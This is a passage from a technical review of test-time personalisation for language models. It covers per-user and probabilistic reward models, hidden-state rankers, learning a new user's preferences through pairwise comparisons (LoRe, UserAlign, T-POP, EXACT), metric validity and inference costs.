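where α is the fraction of users for whom the reward model collapses, and β is the fraction of the other users' items that it ranks backwards. The average correlation is ρ₊ on items it ranks the right way round and ρ₋ on items it ranks backwards. These are the values for headlines (LaMP-4):

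| Reward model | α | β | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.222 | −0.214 | 0.017 |
| Per-user | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.273 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Per-user with learned variance | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.523 | −0.168 | 0.467 |

For the pooled model, the bracket is 0.55 · 0.222 − 0.45 · 0.214 = 0.026, and multiplying by 0.67 gives 0.017. For the model in the last row, which Zhang and He call probabilistic, no users collapse, so the result is the bracket itself, 0.92 · 0.523 − 0.08 · 0.168, or about 0.47.

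The formula's other terms are the same for the oracle, so the effective correlation is also the predicted share of the headroom. With 30 headlines, the headroom was 0.230 − 0.129 = 0.101, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.002 for the pooled model and 0.047 for the probabilistic model. The probabilistic model's measured gain was 0.050.

Across all five tasks and three reward models, the predictions were off by 2.9% on average. That percentage is of the whole score, most of which is the starting value μ, so it makes the predictions look more precise than they are. The largest error, 8.8%, was for the pooled model on headlines. The formula assumes that a reward model is as accurate among the best candidates as among the rest, and best-of-N depends on the best ones. In tests with two other prompts, the headlines chosen by the pooled model scored lower than random choices (0.099 against 0.112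 and 0.316 against 0.376), although a small positive correlation should not lower scores.

### How a learned variance helps

The probabilistic reward model returns two numbers for each candidate: a predicted score m and a variance v, which represents how far off the prediction is likely to be. If the actual score is y, training minimises

½ · log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

Suppose the prediction is off by 0.2. With v = 0.01 the loss is −2.30 + 2.00 = −0.30, and with v = 0.04 it is −1.61 + 0.50 = −1.11. A higher variance therefore lowers the loss when the error is large, while the log term penalizes high variance and so keeps the model from predicting it for every score. The variance also determines how strongly each example changes the prediction, because the negative gradient of the loss with respect to m is (y − m)/v. Raising v from 0.01 to 0.04 reduces the size of this gradient from 20 to 5.

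The reward model therefore learns less from candidates whose scores it cannot predict. Zhang and He argue that this keeps it from flattening its predictions for difficult users and from memorising accidental patterns. In their experiments, collapse disappeared on all five tasks, and the average share of items ranked backwards fell from 25% to 6%.

The system uses the variance, v, only during training and selects answers by m alone. Subtracting twice the square root of v from m, to avoid uncertain candidates, lowered the headline score from 0.179 to 0.169. Training with squared error gave a headline score of 0.139. Adding the variance raised it to 0.156, and adding a loss term that trains the model to order the high-scoring candidates correctly raised it to 0.179. Without the variance, that loss term had no effect.

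### What the probabilistic model achieved

*Test-Time Personalization* reports that the probabilistic model recovers 51% to 84% of the headroom, depending on the task. The tabulated results behind this range come from two prompts, one with a written description of the user's style and one with both that description and retrieved texts. With retrieved texts alone, the model recovered 49% on the headline task. Percentage gains over random choice are harder to interpret because the baseline differs between tables. A score of 0.179 on the headline task is listed as a 39% gain in one table and a 15.5% gain in another. The method also overtook a per-user adapter on three of the five tasks when it had 5 to 10 candidates to choose from.

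Most users have far less history than the people in these tests. Zhang and He chose the 30 users with the longest profiles for each LaMP task and the 20 with the longest for each LongLaMP task. They then retrained the headline reward models on part of each user's data:

| Share of the user's data | Score with 5 candidates | Score with 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.128 | 0.128 |
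| 10% | 0.134 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.141 |
| 100% | not reported | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the data, choosing from 30 candidates is hardly better than choosing at random, and half the data gives about a quarter of the full gain. The difference between the last two rows is surprisingly large, given that the reward model's overall correlation with ROUGE rises only from 0.887 to 0.916.

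Replacing training with a general language model that reads about the user did not work here. Zhang and He gave Qwen3-4B a description of the user and had it compare headlines in a knockout tournament, with 29 comparisons for each set of 30. It agreed with ROUGE in 49.9% of comparisons, no better than chance. They also had a larger GPT model rate each headline from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated only weakly with ROUGE (0.099), but it placed the user's real headline among the top five of 30 in 35% of cases, about twice as often as chance. The ratings evidently reflected something about the user's writing that hardly affects how ROUGE ranks the other candidates.

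### A small ranker that uses the generator's hidden states

Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained one small ranker for each data set, with no separate weights for individual users. It relies on the hidden states of the language model that writes the answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of the question, of the user's profile and of the candidate answer. Each one is a vector of 3,584 numbers.
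2. Join the three vectors and feed them into a network with 2.8 million weights, which returns a score.
3. Repeat this for every candidate and return the one with the highest score.

The language model has already processed each text up to its last token, so the vectors contain much of the information a selector needs. The small network only has to learn to turn these vectors into a score.

The ranker is trained on 64 candidates per prompt, each labelled with its ROUGE-L score against the reference. The researchers standardise each prompt's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, if two prompts have two candidates each, scoring 0.40 and 0.50 for one prompt and 0.05 and 0.15 for the other, both pairs become −1 and +1. The ranker therefore has to learn which candidates are better, because learning which prompts are easy doesn't reduce its error.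 This may be why pooled training worked for paper titles in this study but not in Zhang and He's, where the pooled model learned from unstandardised scores.

The next table shows results with 64 candidates. Ma, Zhang and Zhao also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reward model for each data set to estimate how well a much larger selector could do. The last column gives the reward model's lead over a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker.

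| Data set | Share of headroom, best general reward model | ROUGE-L, ranker | Lead of the fine-tuned 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 4% | 0.159 | 0.012 |
| Paper titles | 2% | 0.396 | 0.019 |
| Tweets | 8% | 0.412 | 0.026 |
| Questions, arts | −5% | 0.155 | 0.006 |
| Questions, lifestyle | −5% | 0.149 | 0.004 |
| Questions, society | 0% | 0.150 | 0.011 |
| Recommendations, Amazon | 23% | 0.265 | 0.004 |
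| Recommendations, Yelp | 6% | 0.192 | 0.006 |
| Recommendations, Google | 11% | 0.169 | 0.008 |

The ranker beat all four general reward models on every data set. The 30-million-parameter version captured 12% to 66% of the headroom, compared with 22% to 70% for the fine-tuned model. The ranker's gain was 45% of the fine-tuned model's on tweets and 94% on Amazon. Varying the ranker's size from 1 to 30 million parameters changed the scores by at most 0.006. The fine-tuned model's scores are not a strict upper limit, because it trained on eight candidates per prompt and at most 1,500 prompts, and more training might improve it. The results for questions are less certain than the rest because each of those test sets has only 77 to 108 prompts.

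### Whether the selection is personal

Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested the selectors on the recommendation data with another user's data in place of the right user's. The ROUGE-L of the chosen answers changed by at most 0.0008, both for their own ranker and for five other trained methods that learn from a user's labelled comparisons. The best of those five, GPO, scored only about 0.005 higher than the ranker, so the labels added little.

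Their explanation is that the profile in the prompt has already made every candidate personal, so the selector only has to pick the one closest to what the user would have written. But a selector that works equally well with the wrong person's data may have learned what the references in each data set typically look like, including their length and format. That can still raise ROUGE, but it would not help a user whose taste differs from other users'.

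Indirect evidence from Zhang and He suggests the opposite. When they removed the per-user LoRA from the reward model, the share of headroom captured on headlines fell from 49% to 17%. But removing it limited the model's ability to adapt to the task as well as to the user. Giving each user someone else's LoRA would separate the two effects.

### Steering with the ranker

The ranker can also guide a single answer as the language model writes it. As in GGRO, the decoder intervenes only when the model is uncertain, here when the entropy of the next-token distribution is above 1. It calculates the gradient of the ranker's score with respect to the current hidden state, then multiplies this gradient by the model's output matrix to get an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds these adjustments to the logits, with more weight when the model is less certain, and picks the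 token with the highest total.

For short texts and questions, a guided answer was on average about as good as the ranker's choice from two to four samples. For recommendations, it was on average about as good as the ranker's choice from one or two. Results on individual data sets varied more. Guided tweets scored 0.426, above the 0.412 for best-of-64, while guided headlines scored 0.136, below the 0.144 for a single sample.

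The ranker may have contributed little to either result. Guided decoding always takes the top token, while the samples came from random draws. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao raised the entropy threshold from 1 to 4, so that the ranker could rarely intervene, the scores changed by less than 0.005 on every data set. So most of the difference between guided answers and samples probably comes from taking the top token.

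### Is the user's own text a good standard?

Both studies treat overlap with a reference as the true preference, although a user may like different wording just as well. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) cites earlier research that found real cases where accuracy scores were high but users had a poor experience. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) extends the objection to measures that compare meaning instead of exact words. These measures also cannot represent one person's taste or allow for several good answers.

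A ranker trained on ROUGE-L might learn only the quirks of that measure, so Ma, Zhang and Zhao also scored its choices with BLEU, which counts how many of a candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L and BLEU agree on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools, but the ranker's choices had higher BLEU scores than those of the general reward models on all nine data sets, by 4% on tweets and 20% to 64% on recommendations. The ranker has therefore learned something broader than ROUGE-L, although both measures count words shared with the same reference text.

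Zhang and He's reply uses a measure they call BERTScore. Standard BERTScore matches individual tokens by meaning, whereas theirs compares one embedding of each whole text, which can still give credit for different wording. On headlines, random choice scored 0.372, the pooled model 0.348, the probabilistic model 0.392 and the ROUGE oracle 0.410. On this measure too, the probabilistic model achieved about half of the oracle's gain over random choice, and the pooled model did worse than random choice. The measure again compares each chosen headline with the single headline the user wrote.

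The references for the three sets of questions come from a benchmark whose answers Gemini 3 Flash wrote, although *Rethinking Personalized Generation* says that the target user wrote the reference in all nine data sets. On those three sets, a high ROUGE score means that a response resembles Gemini's answer rather than the user's own text.

Other metrics measure how a system's output changes between users. One of them, PerSEval, was developed for personalised summaries and penalises inaccuracy. In *Not All Is Lost* (2026), an improvement to one system raised ROUGE-L by 6.6% and several versions of PerSEval by 11% to 19% on the same outputs. ROUGE can therefore understate improvements in how well a system responds to individual users.

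Outside raters would not settle the question, because they don't know the user. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) compared human raters, BLEU, ROUGE and a language-model judge on texts from different generators. The language model agreed best with the assumed ranking of the texts, ahead of the human raters. The tournament in Zhang and He's study performed only at chance level, but texts from different generators are probably easier to tell apart than 30 samples from one model. Asking users which candidates they like would give the most direct evidence. Neither study does this, and Ma, Zhang and Zhao leave a human study of style for future work.

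### Testing reward models on what users need

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's needs in place of the user's text. People who post a question on Stack Exchange often explain their situation in some detail, and LaMP-QA lists points drawn from each explanation that a good answer should cover. For 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

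Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model. Without any information about the user, it chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Differences in general quality explain some of its success, because human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of function words, reached 61% to 65% accuracy.

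When the researchers gave Gemini the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, which is unsurprising because Gemini had written the answers from the same list. Inferring the points from the user's history is the difficult part. Adding ten past questions to the input lowered the reward models' accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first predicted the user's needs from the history and the reward model received that prediction instead of the past questions.

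Accuracy on such pairs poorly predicts how well a reward model will choose from a larger pool. Ma and colleagues had six public reward models each select from 16 answers by a very small language model, and a judge scored the selected answers against the user's points. The rank correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six models. One of the six, with 1.8 billion parameters, was close to chance on the pairs but second best at selecting answers.

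All six nevertheless improved on unselected answers, raising the average score from 0.136 to between 0.179 and 0.226. Two of them were reward models that Ma, Zhang and Zhao had found useless on questions from the same collection. The studies used different generators, and answers from a very small model probably vary more in basic quality, which general reward models can detect. But the contrast suggests that these reward models look worse when judged by ROUGE than when judged by whether the answer meets the user's needs.

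### Learning from a user's past choices

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, use choices that real people made between answers. Their reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score:

1. It reads the new question, the candidate answers and three of the user's past choices.
2. It describes the user and what they probably want in this situation.
3. It turns the description into a list of criteria with weights, such as 30 for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy.
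4. It scores each answer against the criteria.

The criteria can change with the question. When one user asked about music, the model gave some weight to variety, and when the same user asked about moral responsibility, it gave weight to exploring several viewpoints.

The researchers first trained the model on examples written by OpenAI's o3. They then used reinforcement learning to reward evaluations that predicted the user's choice and covered the user's known preferences, and finished with more difficult pairs. The test data come from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and 720 participants in PRISM, a study that focuses on values and controversial topics. The table shows how often versions based on Llama 3.1 8B predicted the user's choice:

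| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge without the user's history | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Trained on everyone's choices, not personalised | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 32 evaluations | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations plus 8 based on similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so most of what the best models predict is taste that users share. Personalisation adds 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Averaging 32 evaluations adds about 3 more points on Chatbot Arena and a little over 2 on PRISM. To find similar users, Zhang, Lin and colleagues group people into 50 clusters by the model's descriptions of them. Replacing 16 of the 32 evaluations with 8 based on similar users' choices reduces the number of evaluations, but it raises accuracy by less than half a point, which is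 within the margin of error. Relying on similar users alone lowers accuracy to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM.

These results are better evidence about preference than ROUGE scores, because the users themselves chose. They are weaker evidence about best-of-N, because two answers from different models may differ in obvious ways, while a selector choosing among 64 samples from one model has to make finer distinctions.

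P-GenRM needs far less history than Zhang and He's per-user reward models, but it still needs some. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two choices, it was less accurate than the reward model trained on everyone's choices, so a service would do better to use the shared model until the user has made a third choice.

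## Learning a new user's preferences by asking

A new user has no past choices for a reward model like P-GenRM to use, but a system can collect some by showing the user two answers and asking which is better. It updates its estimate of the user's reward after each choice, and can then use the estimate to select among the frozen model's answers or steer its decoding. Each choice reveals little, so the system has to learn as much as it can from a few questions. LoRe does this by reducing how much there is to learn about each user, while UserAlign and T-POP do it by choosing which pairs to show.

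### Describing a user with a few weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ingredients. Their reward model gives each answer B numbers instead of one, and user i's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_i(x,y) = w₁·R₁(x,y) + w₂·R₂(x,y) + … + w_B·R_B(x,y)

Each user has their own weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. The functions R₁ to R_B, called reward directions, are the same for everyone. LoRe learns these directions once, together with the weights of existing users, by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to those users' choices. For a new user, it keeps the directions fixed and fits only that user's weights.

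Training finds the directions without naming them, so they need not match any quality that a developer would think of. For an example, suppose that there are just two and that they happen to measure brevity and warmth. A new user puts weight w on brevity and 1 − w on warmth, and makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | First answer's lead in brevity | First answer's lead in warmth | User picks | Possible values of w |
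|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | first | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | second | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | +3 | −5 | first | 0.625 to 0.75 |

In the first comparison, the first answer's total lead is 2w − 2(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 0.5. Each of the other two pairs halves the remaining range, so three choices reduce it to an eighth of its original width.

The last column assumes that the user always picks the answer with the higher reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which LoRe uses, people sometimes pick the other one, and the same choices say less:

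| w | Probability of choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 31% | 86% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 55% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.82 | 78% | 43% | 83% | 28% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 95% | 23% |

The best-fitting weight is 0.82, outside the range in the first table, because the formula allows that the second choice may have been a mistake. Even a weight of 1 remains plausible. The three choices show that this user cares more about brevity than warmth, but not by how much.

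Bose and colleagues tested how well LoRe predicts new users' choices, compared with one reward model trained on everyone's choices:

| Data | Choices from each new user | One reward for all | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users, similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
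| PRISM, 643 new participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated results favor LoRe because each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The other two data sets contain choices by real people. The gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four choices per person, given that fifty choices add only 2.4 points on the summaries. Two earlier personalised reward models did slightly worse than the single shared reward on PRISM's new participants. LoRe doesn't choose which comparisons it learns from, and the experiments only test how well it predicts choices. To produce answers, one would combine the learned weights with a method such as decoding with weighted rewards.

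### Narrowing down a pool

UserAlign does choose its questions. It looks for the best answer in a fixed pool, and it makes the assumption behind the first table above, that every choice is correct. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, represent each answer by an embedding, of 64 numbers for text and 512 for images. The user's reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and nothing is learned from other users. The procedure has four steps:

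1. Generate a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Half are ordinary samples, and half cater to different interests that the model thinks a user might have.
2. Find the weights that best explain the user's choices so far. The answer with the highest reward under these weights is the current favorite.
3. Consider all the weights that are still possible, and find the challenger that could beat the favorite by the largest margin.
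4. If that margin is no more than a threshold ε, return the favorite. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two answers and go back to step 2.

A version that uses the Bradley–Terry formula is guaranteed, with high probability, to return an answer whose reward is within ε of the best. But it rules out weights so slowly that with ε at 0.5 or below it never finished within the limit of 199 questions. UserAlign therefore discards all weights that disagree with any of the user's choices. Pădurean and colleagues justify this by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session about one task.

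However, a single mistaken choice permanently excludes the user's true weights. Someone who picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of making ten choices without a mistake. If contradictory choices rule out all weights, UserAlign uses the weights that fit the choices best. The result may still be a good answer, since several answers in a pool can suit the same person.

In most of the tests, GPT-4o-mini played the user from a short description of a person. The table shows how often it preferred the selected answer to the generator's default answer:

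| Task | Random answer | 20 random pairs | UserAlign, ε = 0.5 | UserAlign, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 54.0% | 90.0% | 100% (11 questions) | 98.7% (19) |
| Travel | 58.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% (12) | 100% (21) |
| Varied questions | 51.7% | 81.6% | 84.8% (5) | 96.3% (21) |
| Images | 40.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% (34) | 94.7% (49) |

UserAlign learns more from each question than random pairing does, but the evaluation doesn't compare it with a simple knockout tournament. If every choice is correct, a knockout finds the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 images in 39, without embeddings or weights. With ε = 0, UserAlign needs at least as many. Its advantage should appear when it stops early or the pool is large. With 1,000 food suggestions, it scored 90.7% after ten questions and 96.7% after twenty, compared with 76.0% and 82.7% for random pairs. But a knockout among 21 of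 those suggestions would also take twenty questions, and it might do just as well on this measure, because a pool of 20 nearly always contains something better than the default.

### Writing the pairs to be compared

T-POP learns from pairs that it writes for the purpose. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, treat the task as a duelling bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, every option the system tries both earns something and teaches it something. In the duelling version, the system learns only which of two options was better. T-POP writes one answer to please the user and another that could also teach it something:

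1. At each position, take the 40 most probable next tokens for each of the two unfinished answers and combine the lists.
2. Continue the first answer with the token that has the highest score, π_ref(v) + ω·r(text so far, v).
3. Continue the second answer with the token that has the highest score plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. When both answers are complete, ask the user to choose.
5. Retrain the reward r, a small network that reads an embedding of the text, on all the choices so far with the Bradley–Terry formula.

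The bonus depends on gradients, which describe how the reward of a text would change if the network's weights changed. If two texts have the same gradient, their rewards rise and fall together, and a choice between them teaches the network nothing. The bonus therefore measures the difference between the two gradients, but counts a difference for less if earlier pairs already had it:

bonus = ν · ω · √(g₁²/V₁ + g₂²/V₂ + …)

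Here g is the difference for each weight of the network, ν sets the amount of exploration, and every V starts at 1 and grows by g² with each comparison. If the network has two weights and the first pair differs by (3, 0), V becomes (10, 1). The square root is then 0.95 for another pair with the same difference and 2 for a pair that differs by (0, 2). T-POP favors the (0, 2) pair, although its difference is smaller, because the first comparison gave no information about the second weight.

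This bonus made a clear difference in a test with Llama 3.1 8B and a user who wants concise answers. After 20 comparisons, T-POP scored 0.64 on the reward model ArmoRM. The score was 0.51 when the second answer was instead randomly sampled from the unguided model, and 0.57 when that sampling was guided by the learned reward.

Like ARGS, T-POP has difficulty judging unfinished answers, because the user compares only complete ones. It also adds the token's probability to the reward, whereas ARGS adds the logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 therefore gains only about 0.01 over one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so T-POP relies mainly on its limit on the number of candidate tokens to keep out junk. Raising that limit from 40 to 80 lowered the score from 0.656 to 0.633.

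In the main experiment, GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, and made 100 comparisons. T-POP's average score was 28% higher than Amulet's on Qwen2-7B, 20% higher on Mistral-7B and about the same on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the improvement came within 20 comparisons, and scores peaked between 40 and 60. On conciseness, T-POP scored 0.56 after five comparisons, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. Linear Alignment scored 0.53 and Amulet 0.67; both were given the preference in words, so they needed no comparisons. The experiment did not include tastes that people can't put into a sentence, for which learning from choices is more useful.

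T-POP assumes Bradley–Terry noise and needs no perfectly consistent user. Qu and colleagues reversed some of the simulated user's choices at random to test this:

| Share of choices reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward network | 0.451 |

The paper concludes that T-POP tolerates moderate noise, but the results in the lower rows are odd. When half the choices are reversed, they contain no information about the preference, yet T-POP keeps more than three quarters of its gain over the untrained network. With 90% reversed, T-POP should learn to write long answers and score below the untrained network, but it still scores above it. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than the user's choices.

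### When preferences change with the topic

LoRe describes each person with one set of weights for every topic. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) argue in *EXACT* that this is a mistake, because people form preferences in response to the task at hand. If someone wants two sentences about the news and ten about a recipe, averaging the two gives six, which is wrong for both topics however much data the system collects.

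EXACT describes preferences with 42 readable attributes, such as "Concise", "Empathetic" and "Storyteller". For each of the user's past comparisons, it looks for the set A of three attributes that best explains the choice, by maximising

log π(chosen answer | x, A) − log π(rejected answer | x, A)

EXACT scores sets of attributes using the frozen model's own probabilities, much as REAR does. Testing every set of three attributes would take 11,480 evaluations per comparison. EXACT instead adds one attribute at a time, choosing the one that helps most, which takes 123 evaluations. On one data set, the sets found this way reached 90% to 97% of the highest possible value. When a new question arrives, the system finds the most similar past question and adds that question's attributes to the prompt, for example "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The user can read these attributes to see what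 the system has inferred.

Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with three other methods on two sets of real people's choices. One put the user's history in the prompt. Drift, an earlier decoding method, gives each user a fixed weight for every attribute and adjusts token probabilities accordingly. The third trained a reward model for each user. The table shows how often each method ranked the answer the user had chosen above the other:

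| Data | Model | History in prompt | Drift | Per-user reward model | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| PRISM | Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| PRISM | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Gemma 2 9B | 63.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
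| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.3% |

The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash read each user's history and compare each method's new summaries with those of the unpersonalised model. EXACT's summaries won 72% to 78% of the time, Drift's 66% to 69%, and the per-user reward model's 64% to 71%.

Each run used only ten users, and on PRISM each user had about 20 comparisons, only four of them for testing. With so few, chance alone should move the accuracy by several points between runs, but the reported standard deviations are about one point or less. The researchers also split the data by comparison rather than by question, so the same question can appear in both the test set and the rest of the data, with different answers. This makes the right attributes easier to find than they would be for a question the user has never asked.

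The evidence that preferences shift with the topic is mixed. In one of the paper's examples, a user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne and flowing prose for last-minute study tips. But the rejected lasagne answer said only that there are many great recipes, so that choice is weak evidence of a formatting preference. The labels of the two data sets also appear to be swapped in these examples. A better test replaced the matched attributes with one fixed set per user, and accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three models. Repeated questions may account for some of that drop, and a profile fitted more carefully to all of a user's choices might have done better than the fixed set.

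A system that asks questions can allow for such shifts by reusing earlier comparisons selectively. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the user compare answers written under different descriptions of how the assistant should behave, drawn from a list of 400. For each new question, the method weights comparisons from earlier questions by how similar those questions are to the new one, and caps their combined weight at that of one question. After ten comparisons per question, a judge preferred the final answer to one without this selection 83.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best rival method. The list comes from the user's history, so the method doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

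### Simulated users, real people and their time

The simulated users differ greatly in how consistent they are. UserAlign used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its choices. In some of Mao and colleagues' tests, the simulated user chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on ROUGE-L, so it picked an answer that scored 0.1 higher only 52% of the time. Real people are presumably somewhere in between. They may also get tired, change their minds after seeing more options, or like neither answer, and none of these simulations includes that.

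Only Pădurean and colleagues let real people use their system. They recruited 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Half of them played a described person, and half followed their own taste. Each participant made 10 comparisons of food suggestions or 20 of images, and then compared the system's choice with the default answer. The table shows how often the choice won:

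| Task | Whose taste | Random answer | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 10 comparisons | described person's | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, 10 comparisons | participant's own | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | described person's | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, 20 comparisons | participant's own | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Asking users to compare pairs clearly helps, even when the pairs are chosen at random. UserAlign's way of choosing pairs adds less, especially when people follow their own taste. Each figure comes from about 120 participants, so UserAlign's 9-point lead for food could be chance, and the 3-point lead for images probably is. Participants had also just seen many of the answers and may have favored one they had already picked. When participants followed their own taste in food, five comparisons were enough to reach 79.2%, so the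 second five added less than the first.

Sessions averaged about 7.5 minutes and paid $1.80. Each choice took roughly 25 seconds, including time spent on the instructions, although each food suggestion was only about a sentence long. At that rate, ten comparisons would take about four minutes, which may be reasonable for a picture someone plans to use but not for a dinner idea. UserAlign also starts over with every new question, and Pădurean and colleagues leave the use of earlier choices to future work.

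T-POP spreads the user's effort over many rounds. In each round, the user chooses between two answers, one of which is always T-POP's best current guess. But each answer can be up to 128 tokens long, so the user may have to read about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, over the twenty rounds that bring most of the benefit.

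## What the methods cost in time and in access to the model

Asking users to compare answers takes up their time. Most other methods take up the server's time instead, and many also make the user wait. Zhang and colleagues timed REAR and its competitors on PrefEval's stated preferences with eight GPUs, the processors that run language models:

| Method | Seconds per answer | Relative to greedy | Answers per second |
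|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.20 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Best-of-16, REAR | 2.80 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-16, self-judged | 4.00 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-16, separate reward model | 4.70 | 23.5 | 0.21 |
| Linear Alignment | 6.19 | 31 | 0.16 |
| Tree search, REAR | 9.60 | 48 | 0.10 |
| Amulet | 18.34 | 92 | 0.05 |

The paper calls the seconds latency, but each figure is 1 divided by the throughput in the last column. A server works on many answers at once, so the figure is the machine time each answer uses, not how long a user waits. If an ordinary answer takes four seconds to write, a server that finishes five per second has about twenty in progress at any moment, and its users wait four seconds rather than 0.20. The table is still a good guide to capacity. Hardware that answers five questions per second with greedy decoding answers about one every three seconds using best-of-16 with REAR.

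Best-of-16 with REAR takes only 14 times as long as greedy decoding, although the model writes 16 answers and then processes each one again to score it. This is probably because the server processes the shared prompt once for all 16 answers and works more efficiently on larger batches. Tree search has roughly the same sample budget but takes 3.4 times as long as best-of-16, presumably because it has to stop at every line break to score the partial answers.

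Linear Alignment and Amulet were slow mostly because of their software. Both ran in the Amulet team's research code, while the other methods ran on vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests at once. Linear Alignment runs the model twice for each token, so an efficient version should take about twice as long as greedy decoding, not 31 times as long. Amulet took 12 seconds longer than Linear Alignment in the same code, probably because it runs 60 iterations per token. Those iterations are equivalent to a single multiplication, so most of the 12 seconds is avoidable.

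### Total work, waiting time and memory

Methods that use the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how long the user waits. The next table compares several under invented conditions. The model takes 0.3 seconds to process a prompt and writes each answer at 50 tokens per second, however many it writes in parallel. Every text is 300 tokens long, and scoring a batch takes half a second.

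| Method | Tokens generated | First words appear after | Answer complete after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 300 | 0.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Token-level steering at half speed | 300 | 0.3 s | 12.3 s |
| Best-of-16, in parallel | 4,800 | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Best-of-16, one after another | 4,800 | 96.8 s | 96.8 s |
| TPO, two rounds of five | 5,700 | 45.6 s | 45.6 s |

Parallel sampling multiplies the work by 16 but hardly delays the finished answer. However, it prevents streaming, which is showing the answer while the model writes it. The user sees nothing until the reward model has scored all 16 answers, because any of them could be chosen. Written revision also prevents streaming, and TPO's seven sequential steps make the wait much longer. Real waits for parallel sampling would be somewhat longer than those in the table, because servers slow down as batches grow and scoring can't finish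 until the longest answer is written.

Token-level steering slows down every token, but the decoder never revises earlier ones, so streaming still works. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that ARGS, with generators and reward models of 8 billion parameters, took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. If the answers had 128 tokens, the length the paper uses for a related estimate, ARGS generated about nine tokens per second. People read roughly five or six tokens per second, so ARGS could stay ahead of a reader.

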